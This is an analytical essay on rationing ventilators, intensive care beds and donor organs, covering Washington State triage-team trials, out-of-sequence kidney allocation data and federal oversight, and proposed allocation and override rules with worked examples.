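### Triage teams in Washington State

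Washington State removed the SOFA score from its triage rules and planned instead to have teams of clinicians estimate each patient's chance of surviving. Between December 2020 and February 2021, researchers there tested such teams with the records of real patients from a Seattle hospital. They analysed 11 sessions with 37 participants in total. Each team had at least two experienced clinicians and someone with training or experience in ethics.

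The teams worked from a short form that experts in disaster planning helped design. It listed the patient's age, severe chronic illnesses, reason for being in hospital and in intensive care, length of stay, severity of lung failure, and whether the patient was getting better or worse. It left out race, sex and disability to limit bias. The researchers told the teams to judge only survival to hospital discharge and to ignore quality of life. A team typically spent 102 seconds on a patient and reviewed 23 patients in a 90-minute session.

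The typical team correctly predicted whether a patient would leave hospital alive in 71% of cases. The published error rates imply that about 58% of the patients the teams reviewed survived, so a team that predicted survival for everyone would have been right about 58% of the time. The teams predicted only 55.5% of the deaths, and about a third of the patients they expected to die survived.

That last figure would be worse in a group with fewer deaths. If 30% of patients died and the teams made errors at the same rates, about 45% of those they marked as unlikely to survive would live with treatment. A hospital that refused ventilators on this basis would turn away nearly as many patients it could have saved as patients it could not.

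The teams also sorted patients into colour bands. After eight sessions, the researchers widened the middle bands because participants felt sure only about patients who were very likely or very unlikely to survive. The table shows the typical share of patients in each band who survived.

| Band | Predicted survival, first eight sessions | Actual | Predicted survival, last three sessions | Actual |
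|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Over 75% | 78% | 90% or more | 75% |
| Orange | 50–75% | 42% | 50–89% | 67% |
| Yellow | 25–49% | 29% | 11–49% | 0% |
| Blue | Under 25% | 33% | 10% or less | 20% |
| Striped | Listed conditions with a very poor outlook | 50% | Same, defined more narrowly | Not used |

The first set of bands divides patients at the same points as Pittsburgh's revised policy. The teams could identify the patients with the best prospects, but they could not tell the yellow patients from the blue ones, although Pittsburgh's policy would put one group a full point ahead of the other. The striped band, meant for conditions such as severe burns or a persistent vegetative state, did worst. Several teams were unsure how to use it, and half of the patients assigned to it survived.

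Agreement between teams was moderate. The researchers measured it with weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, with partial credit for near misses. It was 0.51 in the first eight sessions and 0.67 in the last three. The revised process may have helped, but three sessions are too few to be confident. A patient's priority would still have depended partly on which team was on duty.

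Participants wanted to know how the form was designed and what would happen to patients after their decisions. They also tended to judge each patient against earlier ones, so the researchers gave later teams model cases for each band. But teams can take examples too literally, and the researchers had to discard a twelfth session because the team had treated a list of them as fixed definitions.

The sessions did not compare the teams with a score on the same patients, so they cannot show that human judgment is better than an algorithm. They do suggest why planners were dissatisfied with SOFA. At least three quarters of the patients scored 7 or less, and New York's rules would have put them all in the same lottery. The researchers considered the teams fast and accurate enough to be worth developing. That is reasonable if the alternative is SOFA or a lottery, but much less so if a hospital has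 a well-calibrated model.

Hiding a patient's disability from the triage team keeps the team from marking her down for it out of prejudice, but also from adjusting for it. For the team to adjust, someone who knows her has to disclose the disability, and if her own doctor doesn't, her family can do so on appeal.

### What an appeal could change

The appeals processes in the COVID-era protocols mostly allowed challenges to facts but not to value judgments. New York considered only procedural objections, and Pittsburgh's first policy allowed appeals against initial decisions only for errors in applying the rules.

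The Pittsburgh policy gave patients who were about to lose a ventilator more scope to appeal. The family or the treating doctor would explain to an independent committee why they disagreed, and the triage team would explain its decision. But the committee had to reject any appeal that objected to the framework itself, such as an argument by Iris's family that a 45% chance deserves the same respect as a 60% chance. The family could still argue that the team had misread her lung function.

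There is a good argument for this limit. If a committee could set aside the hospital's goal for one family, persuasive families would do better than others, and patients in identical positions would get different answers. The limit is much harder to defend if nobody could dispute the goal beforehand. The family's objection is then never heard, because it comes too late to change the policy and the committee can't consider it on appeal.

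Appeals on the facts have practical problems too. Relatives may have only minutes to find a mistake, and they first need to know the score and what went into it. Those with medical knowledge will find more mistakes. New York never activated its rules, so nobody knows how often its process would have changed a decision or which families would have used it.

If the committee grants Iris's appeal and lets her keep her ventilator, the patient who was about to receive it goes without. Neither state's process seems to have given that patient's family a hearing.

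## Departures from the ranked list in kidney allocation

Staff who place donor organs in the United States depart from a computed ranking thousands of times a year, and they usually record a code for each patient they skip. Researchers can therefore study these overrides on a far larger scale than those in ventilator triage, since few hospitals used their ventilator protocols.

### How a kidney moves down the list

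About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor. When one becomes available, a computer ranks the compatible patients in what transplant staff call a match run. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, explain that the ranking depends mainly on waiting time. It also accounts for distance and gives priority to children and to patients whose antibodies make them hard to match.

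A regional organ procurement organisation, one of about 55 in the country, recovers the kidney and offers it to these patients in order. Each patient's transplant hospital accepts or refuses the offer on the patient's behalf. After a refusal, staff move down the list.

A kidney deteriorates in cold storage, so too many refusals can leave it unusable. *Out of Sequence Offers* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026) reports that four hours after recovery, staff have on average offered an at-risk kidney to fewer than 17 of the country's more than 200 transplant hospitals. Staff who fear that time will run out can skip the next patients and call a hospital known for accepting difficult kidneys. They often make an "open offer", which lets that hospital choose any of its own patients. The hospitals they skip may never learn that a kidney was available.

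Institutional incentives encourage departures from the ranked list. Federal regulators hold procurement organisations accountable for how many recovered organs reach patients, so staff benefit from placing a kidney with anyone who can use it. By contrast, the American Society of Nephrology notes that some transplant hospitals are cautious about accepting organs because even a small change in their success rate can affect their standing with OPTN, the national transplant network.

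### Two kidneys from one donor

Yu and colleagues count a kidney as out of sequence if a candidate ranked above the recipient has a bypass code. They count three standard codes, such as "offer not made due to expedited placement attempt", and free-text entries containing words like "expedited" or "open offer" as bypass codes. By this definition, staff placed 4,595 kidneys out of sequence in 2024, or 22.6% of that year's deceased-donor kidney transplants. The number in 2020 was 328.

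Procurement organisations defend bypassing as a way to place kidneys that most hospitals do not want. To test this, the paper examines donors who had one kidney placed by following the list and the other by skipping patients on it. For example, a patient at position 30 might accept one kidney, while staff start skipping patients at position 100 and place the other with a patient at position 150. Both kidneys share the donor's age and medical history, so neither factor can explain why staff followed the list for only one. The study found 4,313 such pairs between 2020 and 2024, among 8,544 donors with at least one kidney placed out of sequence.

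The last two columns of the table cover only the out-of-sequence kidneys from these split pairs.

| Year | All kidneys placed out of sequence | Those from split pairs | Median list position at first bypass | Median number of hospitals offered the kidney before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 97 | 393 | 14 |
| 2021 | 789 | 323 | 66 | 13 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 881 | 46 | 13 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 1,315 | 27 | 10 |
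| 2024 | 4,595 | 1,698 | 28 | 10 |

Staff now seem to abandon the list sooner, but the fall from position 393 to position 28 exaggerates the change. The number of hospitals they tried before abandoning it fell only from 14 to 10. In March 2021 the network began to allocate kidneys within circles of 250 nautical miles, which probably mixed patients from more hospitals near the top of each list. The 2020 figure also comes from only 97 kidneys. Even so, by 2024 staff usually started skipping patients well before position 100, the point after which transplant researchers commonly call a kidney hard to place.

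The recipients of the two kidneys differed considerably.

| | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median age of recipient | 57 | 60 |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Transplant before any dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median time on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Median time in cold storage | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |

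The gap in dialysis time is the clearest effect of departing from a list that ranks patients mainly by waiting time. It may also explain part of the gap in insurance. Medicare covers most Americans on long-term dialysis, so a hospital that prefers patients who have not started dialysis will tend to choose privately insured ones, even if nobody looks at their insurance.

A hospital can have medical reasons for such choices. In *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026) compared 89 recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys at the University of Wisconsin with 409 other recipients. The out-of-sequence recipients were older, had waited about 13 months less, and were less likely to have antibodies that endanger a transplant. Older patients need a kidney to last fewer years, and a low risk of rejection helps when surgeons must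 decide quickly. The two groups did not differ significantly by race or sex. Some of the national racial gap may therefore come from which hospitals receive open offers, although 89 patients are too few to rule out a difference within the hospital.

Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in survival. After adjustment, recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys died at 0.84 times the rate of other recipients (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.02), and their kidneys failed at 0.87 times the rate (0.70 to 1.08). This is fairly good evidence that these transplants were not much worse. But the study did not adjust for time on dialysis, and patients with less of it generally do better after a transplant. Better health among the recipients could have masked some harm from the extra five hours in cold storage. The comparison also leaves out the patients staff skipped, who may have stayed on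 dialysis or died waiting.

### What the paired design cannot rule out

The split pairs make it harder to argue that staff bypass the list only for poor-quality kidneys. The in-sequence kidney typically went to a patient around position 9, so at least one hospital near the top of the list wanted a kidney from that donor. But that patient needed only one kidney, and the next willing patient might have been hundreds of places lower.

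The two kidneys also differ. Surgeons can damage one during recovery, or one can have unusual blood vessels, and the national data do not record this. Right kidneys made up 58% of those placed out of sequence. Right kidneys have a shorter vein, which makes them harder to implant, so the imbalance suggests that anatomy mattered in some pairs. Alternatively, the hospital that accepted first may have chosen the left kidney.

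Yu and colleagues expected staff to offer a donor's remaining kidney to the hospital that had just accepted the other one, but only 14% of these kidneys went there. They concede that a hospital may not want to take the same risk twice. Their figures hardly support their claim that using a different hospital led to more time in cold storage. Kidneys that went to a different hospital travelled a median of 171 nautical miles instead of 99, but spent 24.1 hours in cold storage instead of 23.7, a difference that chance could explain.

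### A model of which kidneys go unused

In *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of bypassing by comparing donors with one another. They trained a model on 19,695 donors from January 2022 to June 2023 to predict whether all of a donor's recovered kidneys would go unused, then tested it on 6,090 donors from the second half of 2023.

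The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs include the donor's age, medical history and kidney function, and the refusals hospitals have already sent. A hospital that refuses a kidney for many patients at once probably considers the kidney unsuitable, while a refusal for a single patient may only mean a poor match. Ashlagi and Roth report that the share of kidneys that go unused rises from 28% to 35% with one multi-patient refusal before recovery, and to 88% with such refusals from five hospitals. The share falls to 12% with one single-patient refusal.

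The model had an AUC of 0.90 when it used the refusals received by the time surgeons clamped the donor's blood vessels to remove the organs. A version that used biopsy results from three hours later, but no refusals, had an AUC of 0.88. Staff could therefore use early refusals to identify a difficult kidney while they still have time to act.

| Donors in the test | Number | Average predicted chance of nonuse |
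|---|---|---|
| All transplanted kidneys placed in sequence | 3,734 | 0.22 |
| At least one kidney placed out of sequence | 960 | 0.40 |
| No recovered kidney used | 1,396 | 0.72 |

The predictions are too high to use as actual risks. They average about 36% across all 6,090 donors, but only 23% had no kidney used. But the model ranks donors well, and it ranked donors whose kidneys staff placed out of sequence as harder to place than donors whose kidneys were offered in list order. This was also true among donors with similar scores on the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), the standard 0-to-100 measure on which a higher score means the kidney is likely to fail sooner.

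### How both findings can hold

The model gives both kidneys from a donor the same score, so the score cannot explain why staff followed the list for one and bypassed it for the other. The paired study cannot show whether donors with bypassed kidneys are harder cases than other donors, because it only compares kidneys from the same donor. Staff could be bypassing the list more often for difficult donors and also bypassing it when they have no need to.

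Such a mixture could produce an average of 0.40, for example if 60 of 100 donors had a score of 0.6 and the other 40 had a score of 0.1. Staff could probably have placed most kidneys from those 40 donors by following the list. Guan and colleagues also found that donors with one kidney placed out of sequence generally had lower predicted nonuse than donors with both placed that way, so the split pairs were generally easier to place.

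*Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* (Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that out-of-sequence placements are a mixture of rescues and other decisions. Hospitals had declined 33% of the out-of-sequence kidneys at least 100 times each, which makes it plausible that staff were saving them from being discarded, but the other 67% had fewer refusals. Procurement organisations placed between 0% and 43% of their kidneys out of sequence. Differences in the quality of local kidneys seem unlikely to explain such a wide range.

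None of these studies shows what would have happened to a kidney if staff had kept to the list instead of bypassing it. The data also omit cases in which staff bypassed the list and still could not place the kidney, so nobody can calculate how often bypassing succeeds.

How many patients lose their turn for each kidney saved depends on how many kidneys would go unused with and without bypassing the list. Suppose 40 of 100 difficult kidneys go unused when staff follow the list and 30 when they bypass it. Ten more people get a transplant, but 60 kidneys that higher-ranked patients would have received go to someone else. For 100 easier kidneys, bypassing might reduce the number unused from 5 to 4, so one more person gets a transplant and 95 kidneys go to different patients. A good model, tested in a trial, could estimate these numbers. Deciding how many patients may lose their turn for each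 additional transplant is a value judgment, which procurement staff now make case by case.

Ashlagi and Roth would instead have a computer revise the ranking under published rules as refusals and biopsy results arrive. They also want the network to test such rules in regional experiments, which could supply the missing comparison.

### Discarded kidneys, livers and lungs

The share of recovered kidneys that went unused rose while transplants that bypassed the ranked list became more common. Hooper Lundy's *Health Equity*, a law firm's summary of a national study, reports that out-of-sequence transplants grew from 2% of the total in 2020 to 16% in 2023, while the proportion of kidneys discarded rose by 6.8% (apparently percentage points). *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025), from AOPO, the procurement organisations' association, reports that 9,266 kidneys were recovered but not transplanted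 in 2024, an increase of 83% in five years.

HRSA, the network's federal overseer, treats this as evidence against bypassing. HRSA's *Staying Compliant* adds that organisations that bypass the list more often tend to have more unused organs. But an organisation that recovers more poor-quality kidneys will have more left over and more reason to bypass the list, even if every bypass helps. The figures therefore show that bypassing did not solve the problem of waste, but they don't rule out that it saved some kidneys.

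Liver allocation changed in much the same way. *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of allocations made out of sequence rose from 5% to 18%, and that staff began bypassing the ranked list progressively earlier. Procurement organisations that bypassed the list more often did not obtain more usable organs per donor. This is again a comparison between organisations, so it cannot show whether a particular liver would otherwise have gone to waste.

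Out-of-sequence allocation is less common for lungs than for kidneys or livers. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* puts the out-of-sequence share at the median procurement organisation at 10.7% for lungs, 16.1% for livers and 18.5% for kidneys in the year to November 2025. In a letter about the board's decision to give distance more weight in the lung score, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argued that the problem had "largely resolved itself" for lungs.

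### The federal response and the rate since

HRSA (2025) sent the network a directive on 21 February 2025 with four demands, due by the end of March:

- a plan to fix the rules, including clearer refusal codes, audits of the vague code "other, specify", a definition of an offer, and a ban on offering organs to hospitals instead of to individual patients
- a plan to make members comply with the law
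- publication of every approved experiment with faster placement, and its results
- a tool to show the public how often patients miss organs because staff skipped them

In the letter, HRSA also rejected the main legal defence of bypassing. Federal rules let a transplant hospital give an organ to a different patient if the intended recipient cannot use it and it would otherwise be wasted. HRSA said that this exception does not allow procurement organisations to make offers out of sequence. It also objected to offers by text message and personal phone, which auditors cannot see. In a footnote, it noted that members of the network's compliance committee were worried about how many organs one procurement organisation sent out of sequence to a hospital with business ties to its chief executive.

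In June 2025 the organ transplant network finalised a standard definition of departures from the ranked list, based on five bypass codes, including "other, specify". *Staying Compliant* told procurement organisations that summer to follow the match run because no exceptions for faster placement were in force. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that a public dashboard followed on 27 August. HRSA also began sending each procurement organisation a monthly report comparing its bypasses with the national pattern.

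AOPO, the association of organ procurement organisations, calls out-of-sequence placements "rescue pathways". It blames HRSA for halting a network task force on organ waste, and wants rules that make it easier for hospitals to accept organs.

*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. The share of transplanted kidneys that staff had placed out of sequence fell from 20.2% to 16.8%. The share of recovered kidneys that went unused also fell, from 30.3% to 28.0%, so the predicted surge in unused kidneys did not occur in that period.

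The crackdown may still have caused harm. Surgeons recovered 1,191 fewer kidneys in the second year and transplanted 155 fewer. If procurement organisations stopped recovering some kidneys they expected to have trouble placing, the share unused would fall even if they placed the rest no better. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) describes the wider decline in donations during investigations of the transplant system. The network had also removed donor race and hepatitis C from the KDPI in October 2024, which changed the order in which patients received offers. He and colleagues, one of whom sits on the network's board, do not try to separate these causes.

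The out-of-sequence share fell in every group except the lowest-quality kidneys, those with a KDPI above 85, where it was 29.6% before and 30.7% after. If this pattern reflects a choice by staff, they cut back on bypassing the list where it was least justified as a way to save a kidney from going unused.

Changes in recording could also explain some of the decline. Guan and colleagues counted 4,385 out-of-sequence kidneys in 2022 and 2023 using three standard codes. Yu and colleagues, who also searched free text, reported figures that add up to 5,578 for the same years. The two teams excluded different donors, so coding accounts for only part of the gap. If staff switched from bypass codes to ordinary refusal codes because auditors were watching, the measured rate would fall even if they skipped just as many patients.

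OPTN (2026) reported in April that out-of-sequence allocation had declined since 2025. A working group had drafted criteria for moving hard-to-place kidneys to a faster official route, but parts of its plan were still in development or on hold. Until such a route exists, procurement staff trying to place a deteriorating kidney must either follow the original list or break the rules.

### How far the lesson carries to ventilators

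The rates of departure from the kidney list do not predict how often a triage officer would override a ranking in a ventilator shortage. Procurement staff have hours to collect refusals and biopsy results, while she may have only minutes. Regulators also don't reward her hospital for putting more patients on ventilators.

The rescue argument is also much weaker for ventilators because, unlike kidneys, they do not spoil when unused. A patient passed over for a kidney can usually stay on dialysis and wait for another, but a patient who loses a ventilator is likely to die. An override that saves no additional life is therefore much harder to excuse in ventilator triage.

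The kidney data are more relevant to exceptions that have no agreed limits. Bypassing the ranked list was supposed to be rare, but within a few years it accounted for more than a fifth of kidney transplants, and the patients who benefited were better off on average. Ventilator protocols could have the same problem in a long surge if hospitals let staff depart from the ranking in "exceptional" cases and nobody counts those cases. The state guidelines of spring 2020 included no plans for such a count.

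Timing would also matter more for ventilators. Procurement organisations have 30 days to enter their bypass codes (OPTN, 2025), which is soon enough for a national audit. But the family of a patient who has just lost a ventilator would need the reason immediately to contest the decision.

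## Designs for allocating ventilators, intensive care beds and organs

Procurement staff had no agreed limits on exceptions to the kidney list. A triage officer cannot write such limits in the middle of a surge, so someone has to decide beforehand who or what settles each part of an allocation. Four rules can sort the parts:

- Optimization settles a question when the goal is fixed and outcomes can show who was right.
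- A public body settles it in advance when people who agree on the facts still disagree.
- Case review settles it when a patient has relevant facts that the model lacks, or when the law requires individual assessment.
- A lottery settles what remains.

### The test applied to each decision

Most decisions combine several kinds of question, so the table divides them.

| Decision | Optimization | Public body, in advance | Case review | Lottery |
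|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring a shortage | Forecasts of demand and supply | How bad a shortage must be | Whether this hospital has tried transfers | – |
| The pool | – | Who competes, and whether home ventilators stay out | Whether the patient needs and wants treatment | – |
| The goal | What each goal would cost in lives or years | Lives, life-years, equal chances or a mixture | – | – |
| Permitted criteria | How much accuracy each criterion adds | Which criteria are off limits, within the law | – | – |
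| Prediction | Choice and calibration of the model | What counts as survival, and for how long | Wrong inputs and distortions from disability | – |
| Ranking rule | Weights that best serve the goal | How much of one goal to give up for another | – | – |
| Ties | The smallest difference the model can detect | The smallest difference that should count | – | Everyone still tied |
| Reassessment | When prognosis becomes clearer | Whether staff may withdraw treatment, and for how large a difference | Each proposed withdrawal | – |
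| Override | Whether past corrections improved predictions | The list of permitted reasons | Whether a reason applies to this patient | – |
| Appeal | How often appeals uncover errors | The grounds for appeal | The disputed facts | – |

OPTN (2025) describes how its kidney committee defined "hard to place" for a proposed faster allocation route. In 2023, 28% of recovered kidneys went unused. The rate was 64% among donors with at least two traits from a list, such as more than five years of high blood pressure, and 79% among those with at least three. Requiring two traits would cover 23% of donors, and requiring three would cover 8%.

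Choosing between two traits and three requires a value judgment, even with all these figures available. The committee chose two because it did not want to be too prescriptive. More than a third of the kidneys in that wider group had gone to a recipient without the new route, so the choice also affects how many patients lose their turn for a kidney that did not need it.

The test is of limited use in the first weeks of a new disease, because outcomes can show who was right only after doctors have treated some patients. Until then, a public body must pick a provisional cutoff and a date for revising it. The test also gives public bodies more authority than some people would accept. Someone who agrees with Taurek, for example, would leave far more to the lottery. If a public body declines to act, as Maryland's governor did, hospitals can agree on a common rule and publish it so that patients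 can dispute it, but hospitals have a weaker claim than a public body to decide for everyone.

Even a public body that is willing to consult others can change a policy before hearing from them. In June 2025 an HRSA representative told the kidney committee that deciding how to use kidneys of different quality requires experts, patients and families, and that HRSA would not make that decision itself, according to OPTN (2025). The lung score was later changed to give distance more weight. Whether this reduces out-of-sequence allocation is a factual question, which the lung committee wanted to keep monitoring, but how much access it is acceptable for patients with blood type O to lose in exchange is a value judgment. The Lung Transplant Foundation asked the network to explain how it had used expert advice and clinical evidence. HRSA announced that the network would take public comments on updates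 to the lung policy until 3 July, but by then the new weight was already in force.

### Three designs for different amounts of time

The less time staff have, the more they must settle in advance. The table sets out a possible design for each resource.

| | Ventilators in a surge | Intensive care beds on busy days | Organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a decision | Minutes to hours | Hours | Hours for an organ, years for the rules |
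| Who sets the goal | State health department, after public forums | Hospital board with patient members | The national network's board, after public comment |
| What the model computes | Chance of leaving hospital alive, in bands | How much intensive care would lower the risk of death | Each patient's score, and the chance that the organ goes unused |
| What triggers review | A doubtful input or a proposed withdrawal | A refusal or early discharge for lack of a bed | A request to leave the ranked order |
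| Who reviews | Triage officer and a clinician treating neither patient | Senior intensive care doctor from another unit | Reviewer on call for the network, then its compliance committee |
| What staff log | Ventilators within reach, inputs, band, draw and override | Whether the reason was "no benefit" or "no bed", and what happened next | Every offer, refusal and skipped patient, with the time |

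#### Ventilators in a surge

Triage should start with a count of the available ventilators. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* describes a clinician who did not know that the state had just delivered several ventilators to the hospital. The clinician found out in time to prevent decisions that might have led to deaths. The paper recommends regional centres that move patients between hospitals, so that one hospital doesn't ration while another has room.

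If ventilators run short, the model estimates each patient's chance of leaving hospital alive with a ventilator and sorts patients into bands. Staff go through the bands in order and draw lots within each. Prognosis is an acceptable substitute for benefit because nearly everyone who needs a ventilator dies without one. Early in an outbreak the bands should be wide, since nobody knows how accurate the model is for the new disease. Analysts can narrow them as data on patient outcomes arrive.

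*Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* is more sceptical of scores. It recommends using them only as one factor in an individual assessment, and favours quick access to expert advice until better scores exist. It also recommends that triage teams disregard age. The design above follows its advice on individual assessment but still uses a model to rank patients, which is defensible only if the model has performed well on recent local patients. The public body should decide whether to leave out age, after finding out how many more patients would die as a result.

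Withdrawal needs a higher threshold than a first allocation. The same paper rejects moving a ventilator for a "possible better chance of survival". It requires a significant difference that more than one expert accepts, after the first patient has had a long enough trial. It doesn't specify how large the difference must be. A public body could choose 30 percentage points, but no experiment could show that 30 is the right threshold rather than 20.

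#### Intensive care beds on busy days

On a busy day without a declared crisis, a hospital still owes every patient ordinary care, so the model should identify transfers that do little or no harm. Suppose Mia has a 12% risk of dying on a ward and a 5% risk in intensive care, while Noah's risks are 40% and 37%. Noah is much sicker, but the only free intensive care bed would lower Mia's risk by seven percentage points and his by three. The model would also identify patients who could safely leave intensive care, which might free a bed for Noah too.

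These differences are the weakest part of the design, because benefit is hard to estimate from hospital records. But busy days are common, so a hospital could run a trial, showing the model's estimates for a random half of bed requests and comparing deaths between the two halves.

The reason for a refusal may be the most useful entry in the log. According to *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, physicians said in confidence that during the pandemic they had not offered ventilation to patients who would ordinarily have received it, and some confused a shortage with futility. If doctors must record either "would not help" or "would help, but no bed", managers can see rationing that nobody has declared, and a run of "no bed" entries is evidence for declaring a shortage. A doctor could still enter the wrong reason, so the reviewer should also check some of the "would not help" cases.

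#### Organs

Organ planners have years to choose weights, but procurement staff have only hours to place an organ, so the rules for faster placement have to be set before surgeons recover it. The kidney committee's 2025 proposal would let each transplant programme record whether a patient is willing to take a kidney placed this way, how far away the donor may be, and how long the kidney may have been in cold storage if it comes from more than 250 nautical miles away. Staff could then skip patients who have already said no. An open offer leaves that choice to the hospital after the kidney becomes available.

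Organ systems can also hold their lottery when patients register. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (2026) designs a system for regions that will share organs only if sharing does not leave their own patients worse off. The paper's algorithm produces one fixed priority list. A single draw places each patient in a tier of that list, and the system then uses the list to allocate every organ, with no further draws. Nobody has to draw lots while an organ deteriorates, and auditors can check each allocation against the list. But a patient who draws a low tier keeps it, whereas a new draw for each organ would give her another chance.

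### The override rule

Oregon's chart lets staff adjust a score that does not fit the clinical picture, but it has no list of acceptable reasons. A stricter rule would allow an override only for one of these:

1. An input is wrong, missing or out of date.
2. A disability or long-standing condition distorts an input.
3. A clinical fact that the model does not use changes the patient's chance of survival.
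4. The patient no longer needs or wants the treatment, or cannot use it.
5. For organs, the kidney or other organ meets the written criteria for faster placement.

Another clinician can check each of these against evidence. A belief that the patient deserves a chance is not on the list, because the public body has already decided how much weight to give such claims.

The record must identify the displaced patient. If the officer moves Iris up, the entry includes Jack's name, his predicted chance and, later, what happened to him. The reviewer should also use the entry to check Jack's data as carefully as Iris's, because staff who search only her data will miss errors in his. For a kidney, the entry would list every skipped patient whose hospital had not refused it.

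A second reviewer who treats neither patient then has to agree. *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* gives one reason for this safeguard. Patients in ordinary care benefit from an accurate forecast, but when two patients compete for a ventilator, each benefits from a favourable forecast, accurate or not, and a loyal doctor may lean towards giving one. Evidence from before the shortage, such as an old lung test, is therefore more convincing than a doctor's new impression.

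The codes for these reasons must exist before anyone needs them, because introducing them can be slow. In its reply to HRSA's directive, the organ network estimated that revising its refusal and bypass codes and introducing the new ones would take 14 to 19 months (OPTN, 2025). It also warned that the code "other, specify" does not always mark a skipped patient. Staff may also enter it when they generate a new list for an organ that a patient already refused on the old one. Auditors would have to read the free text to distinguish these refusals from skipped patients.

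Audits should cover both rejected and approved override requests, sorted by race, age, disability and insurance. Otherwise a hospital could approve the same share of requests for every group and miss that doctors rarely make requests for Black patients. Auditors should also check whether the corrected survival estimates were accurate. Suppose overrides raise patients' predicted survival from 45% to 65% on average. After 20 overrides, the original estimates predict 9 survivors and the corrected ones 13, a gap too small to show reliably which were better. After 100, the predictions are 45 and 65, a gap large enough that auditors should be able to tell. Most hospitals would have fewer than 100 overrides in a surge, so they would have to pool their records.

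### Moving a ventilator from a 60% chance to a 45% chance

Suppose the protocol ranks patients by their chance of leaving hospital alive. The model estimates that chance at 60% for Jack and 45% for Iris, and each will die without the last ventilator. Staff have assigned it to Jack but have not yet connected him. The triage officer can reassign it to Iris only if new information shifts the estimates by more than 15 percentage points in her favor, or if the protocol already includes a reason to do so.

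Iris's old records could contain such a fact. If they show that her lung readings were equally poor two years ago, when she was well, the correction raises her estimate by 20 points to 65%, so she goes first.

Correcting Iris's chance to 55% would add only 10 points, and Jack would keep his place. But the second reviewer might then find that Jack's latest blood test lowers his chance to 50%. Together, the two corrections would close the 15-point gap and put Iris ahead by five.

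The reviewers may not be sure that the old readings explain the new ones. If the probability that they do is *p*, Iris's chance is 65% with probability *p* and 45% otherwise, or (45 + 20*p*)% on average. This exceeds Jack's 60% only when *p* is above 75%, so it is not enough for the explanation to be plausible.

If a protocol instead uses bands, with one from 50% to 74% and the next from 25% to 49%, a five-point correction puts Iris in Jack's band, and a draw decides between them. Whoever sets the bands therefore also determines how strong the evidence for an override has to be.

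Some reasons for an allocation don't require a new estimate of survival. If the public body has reserved three ventilators in ten for a lottery among everyone who could benefit, and Iris wins the draw, she receives one with an estimated 45% chance of survival. No new estimate is needed if Jack declines ventilation, either. Neither case counts as an override, because the officer is following the protocol.

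If the officer accepts both estimates and simply thinks that Iris has an equal claim, Jack gets the ventilator. The officer can ask the public body to change the goal for later patients. Giving the ventilator to the patient in Iris's position in a hundred such cases would lead to 15 more deaths on average, and Jack had no chance to argue against the officer's view. The rule will still seem harsh to anyone who agrees with the officer.

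If Jack is already on the ventilator, even the correction to 65% would not justify moving it. A five-point lead is too small to count as a significant difference, and he may not have had an adequate trial on the ventilator.

### Choosing outcomes before weights

The best-known published proposal for organs is *Ethics-by-design* (Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues, 2022), which describes a tool that lets people without technical training compare the results of many possible policies before they settle on values. Papalexopoulos and colleagues later used this approach for the US lung score. They argue that people find it easier to debate outcomes, such as deaths and travel distance, than the weights in a formula.

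This design follows the sorting test closely, since people choose the outcomes and a computer finds the weights. But a value judgment can still be left to the computer when the targets can't all be met together. In that case, the lung tool searched for the weights with the smallest total shortfall, measuring each shortfall as a percentage of its target. By default, missing a target for children's transplants by 10% counts the same as missing a distance target by 10%. A committee should decide how much each shortfall counts, rather than leave it to the default.

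Simulated results also depend on the assumption that staff will follow the list. For kidneys, OPTN reports that an MIT team examined 50,000 simulated policies and found many that might reduce the number of unused organs. The national registry's simulator can estimate how many kidneys will go unused, but it doesn't model out-of-sequence allocation, in which staff bypass patients on the list, or how long a kidney has been in cold storage when it is accepted. The MIT team was still exploring whether it could model out-of-sequence allocation. Without it, an optimizer may select a policy that staff won't follow in practice.

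Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, infer how much people value each outcome from their choices. Participants compared two systems for allocating hearts, rather than choosing which of two patients should live, as in the kidney exchange survey. The systems differed on six outcomes, including life-years gained, deaths on the waiting list and distance. From about 40 comparisons per person, the software estimated the weights that each of 26 participants gave to these outcomes. On average, they gave 37% of the weight to life-years gained from a transplant, 28% to survival on the waiting list and 4% to distance.

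The fitted weights correctly predicted 76% of participants' answers to further comparisons. For the 13 people who also explained their choices in writing, the weights predicted 82% of answers correctly, while language models that read those explanations predicted at most 79%.

The team then trained a neural network on US records from January to March 2019 to allocate hearts according to the average weights. They tested it on records from the rest of that year.

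| Simulated result | Current policy | Most life-years gained | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Average distance in miles | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best possible score | 66% | 92% | 95% |

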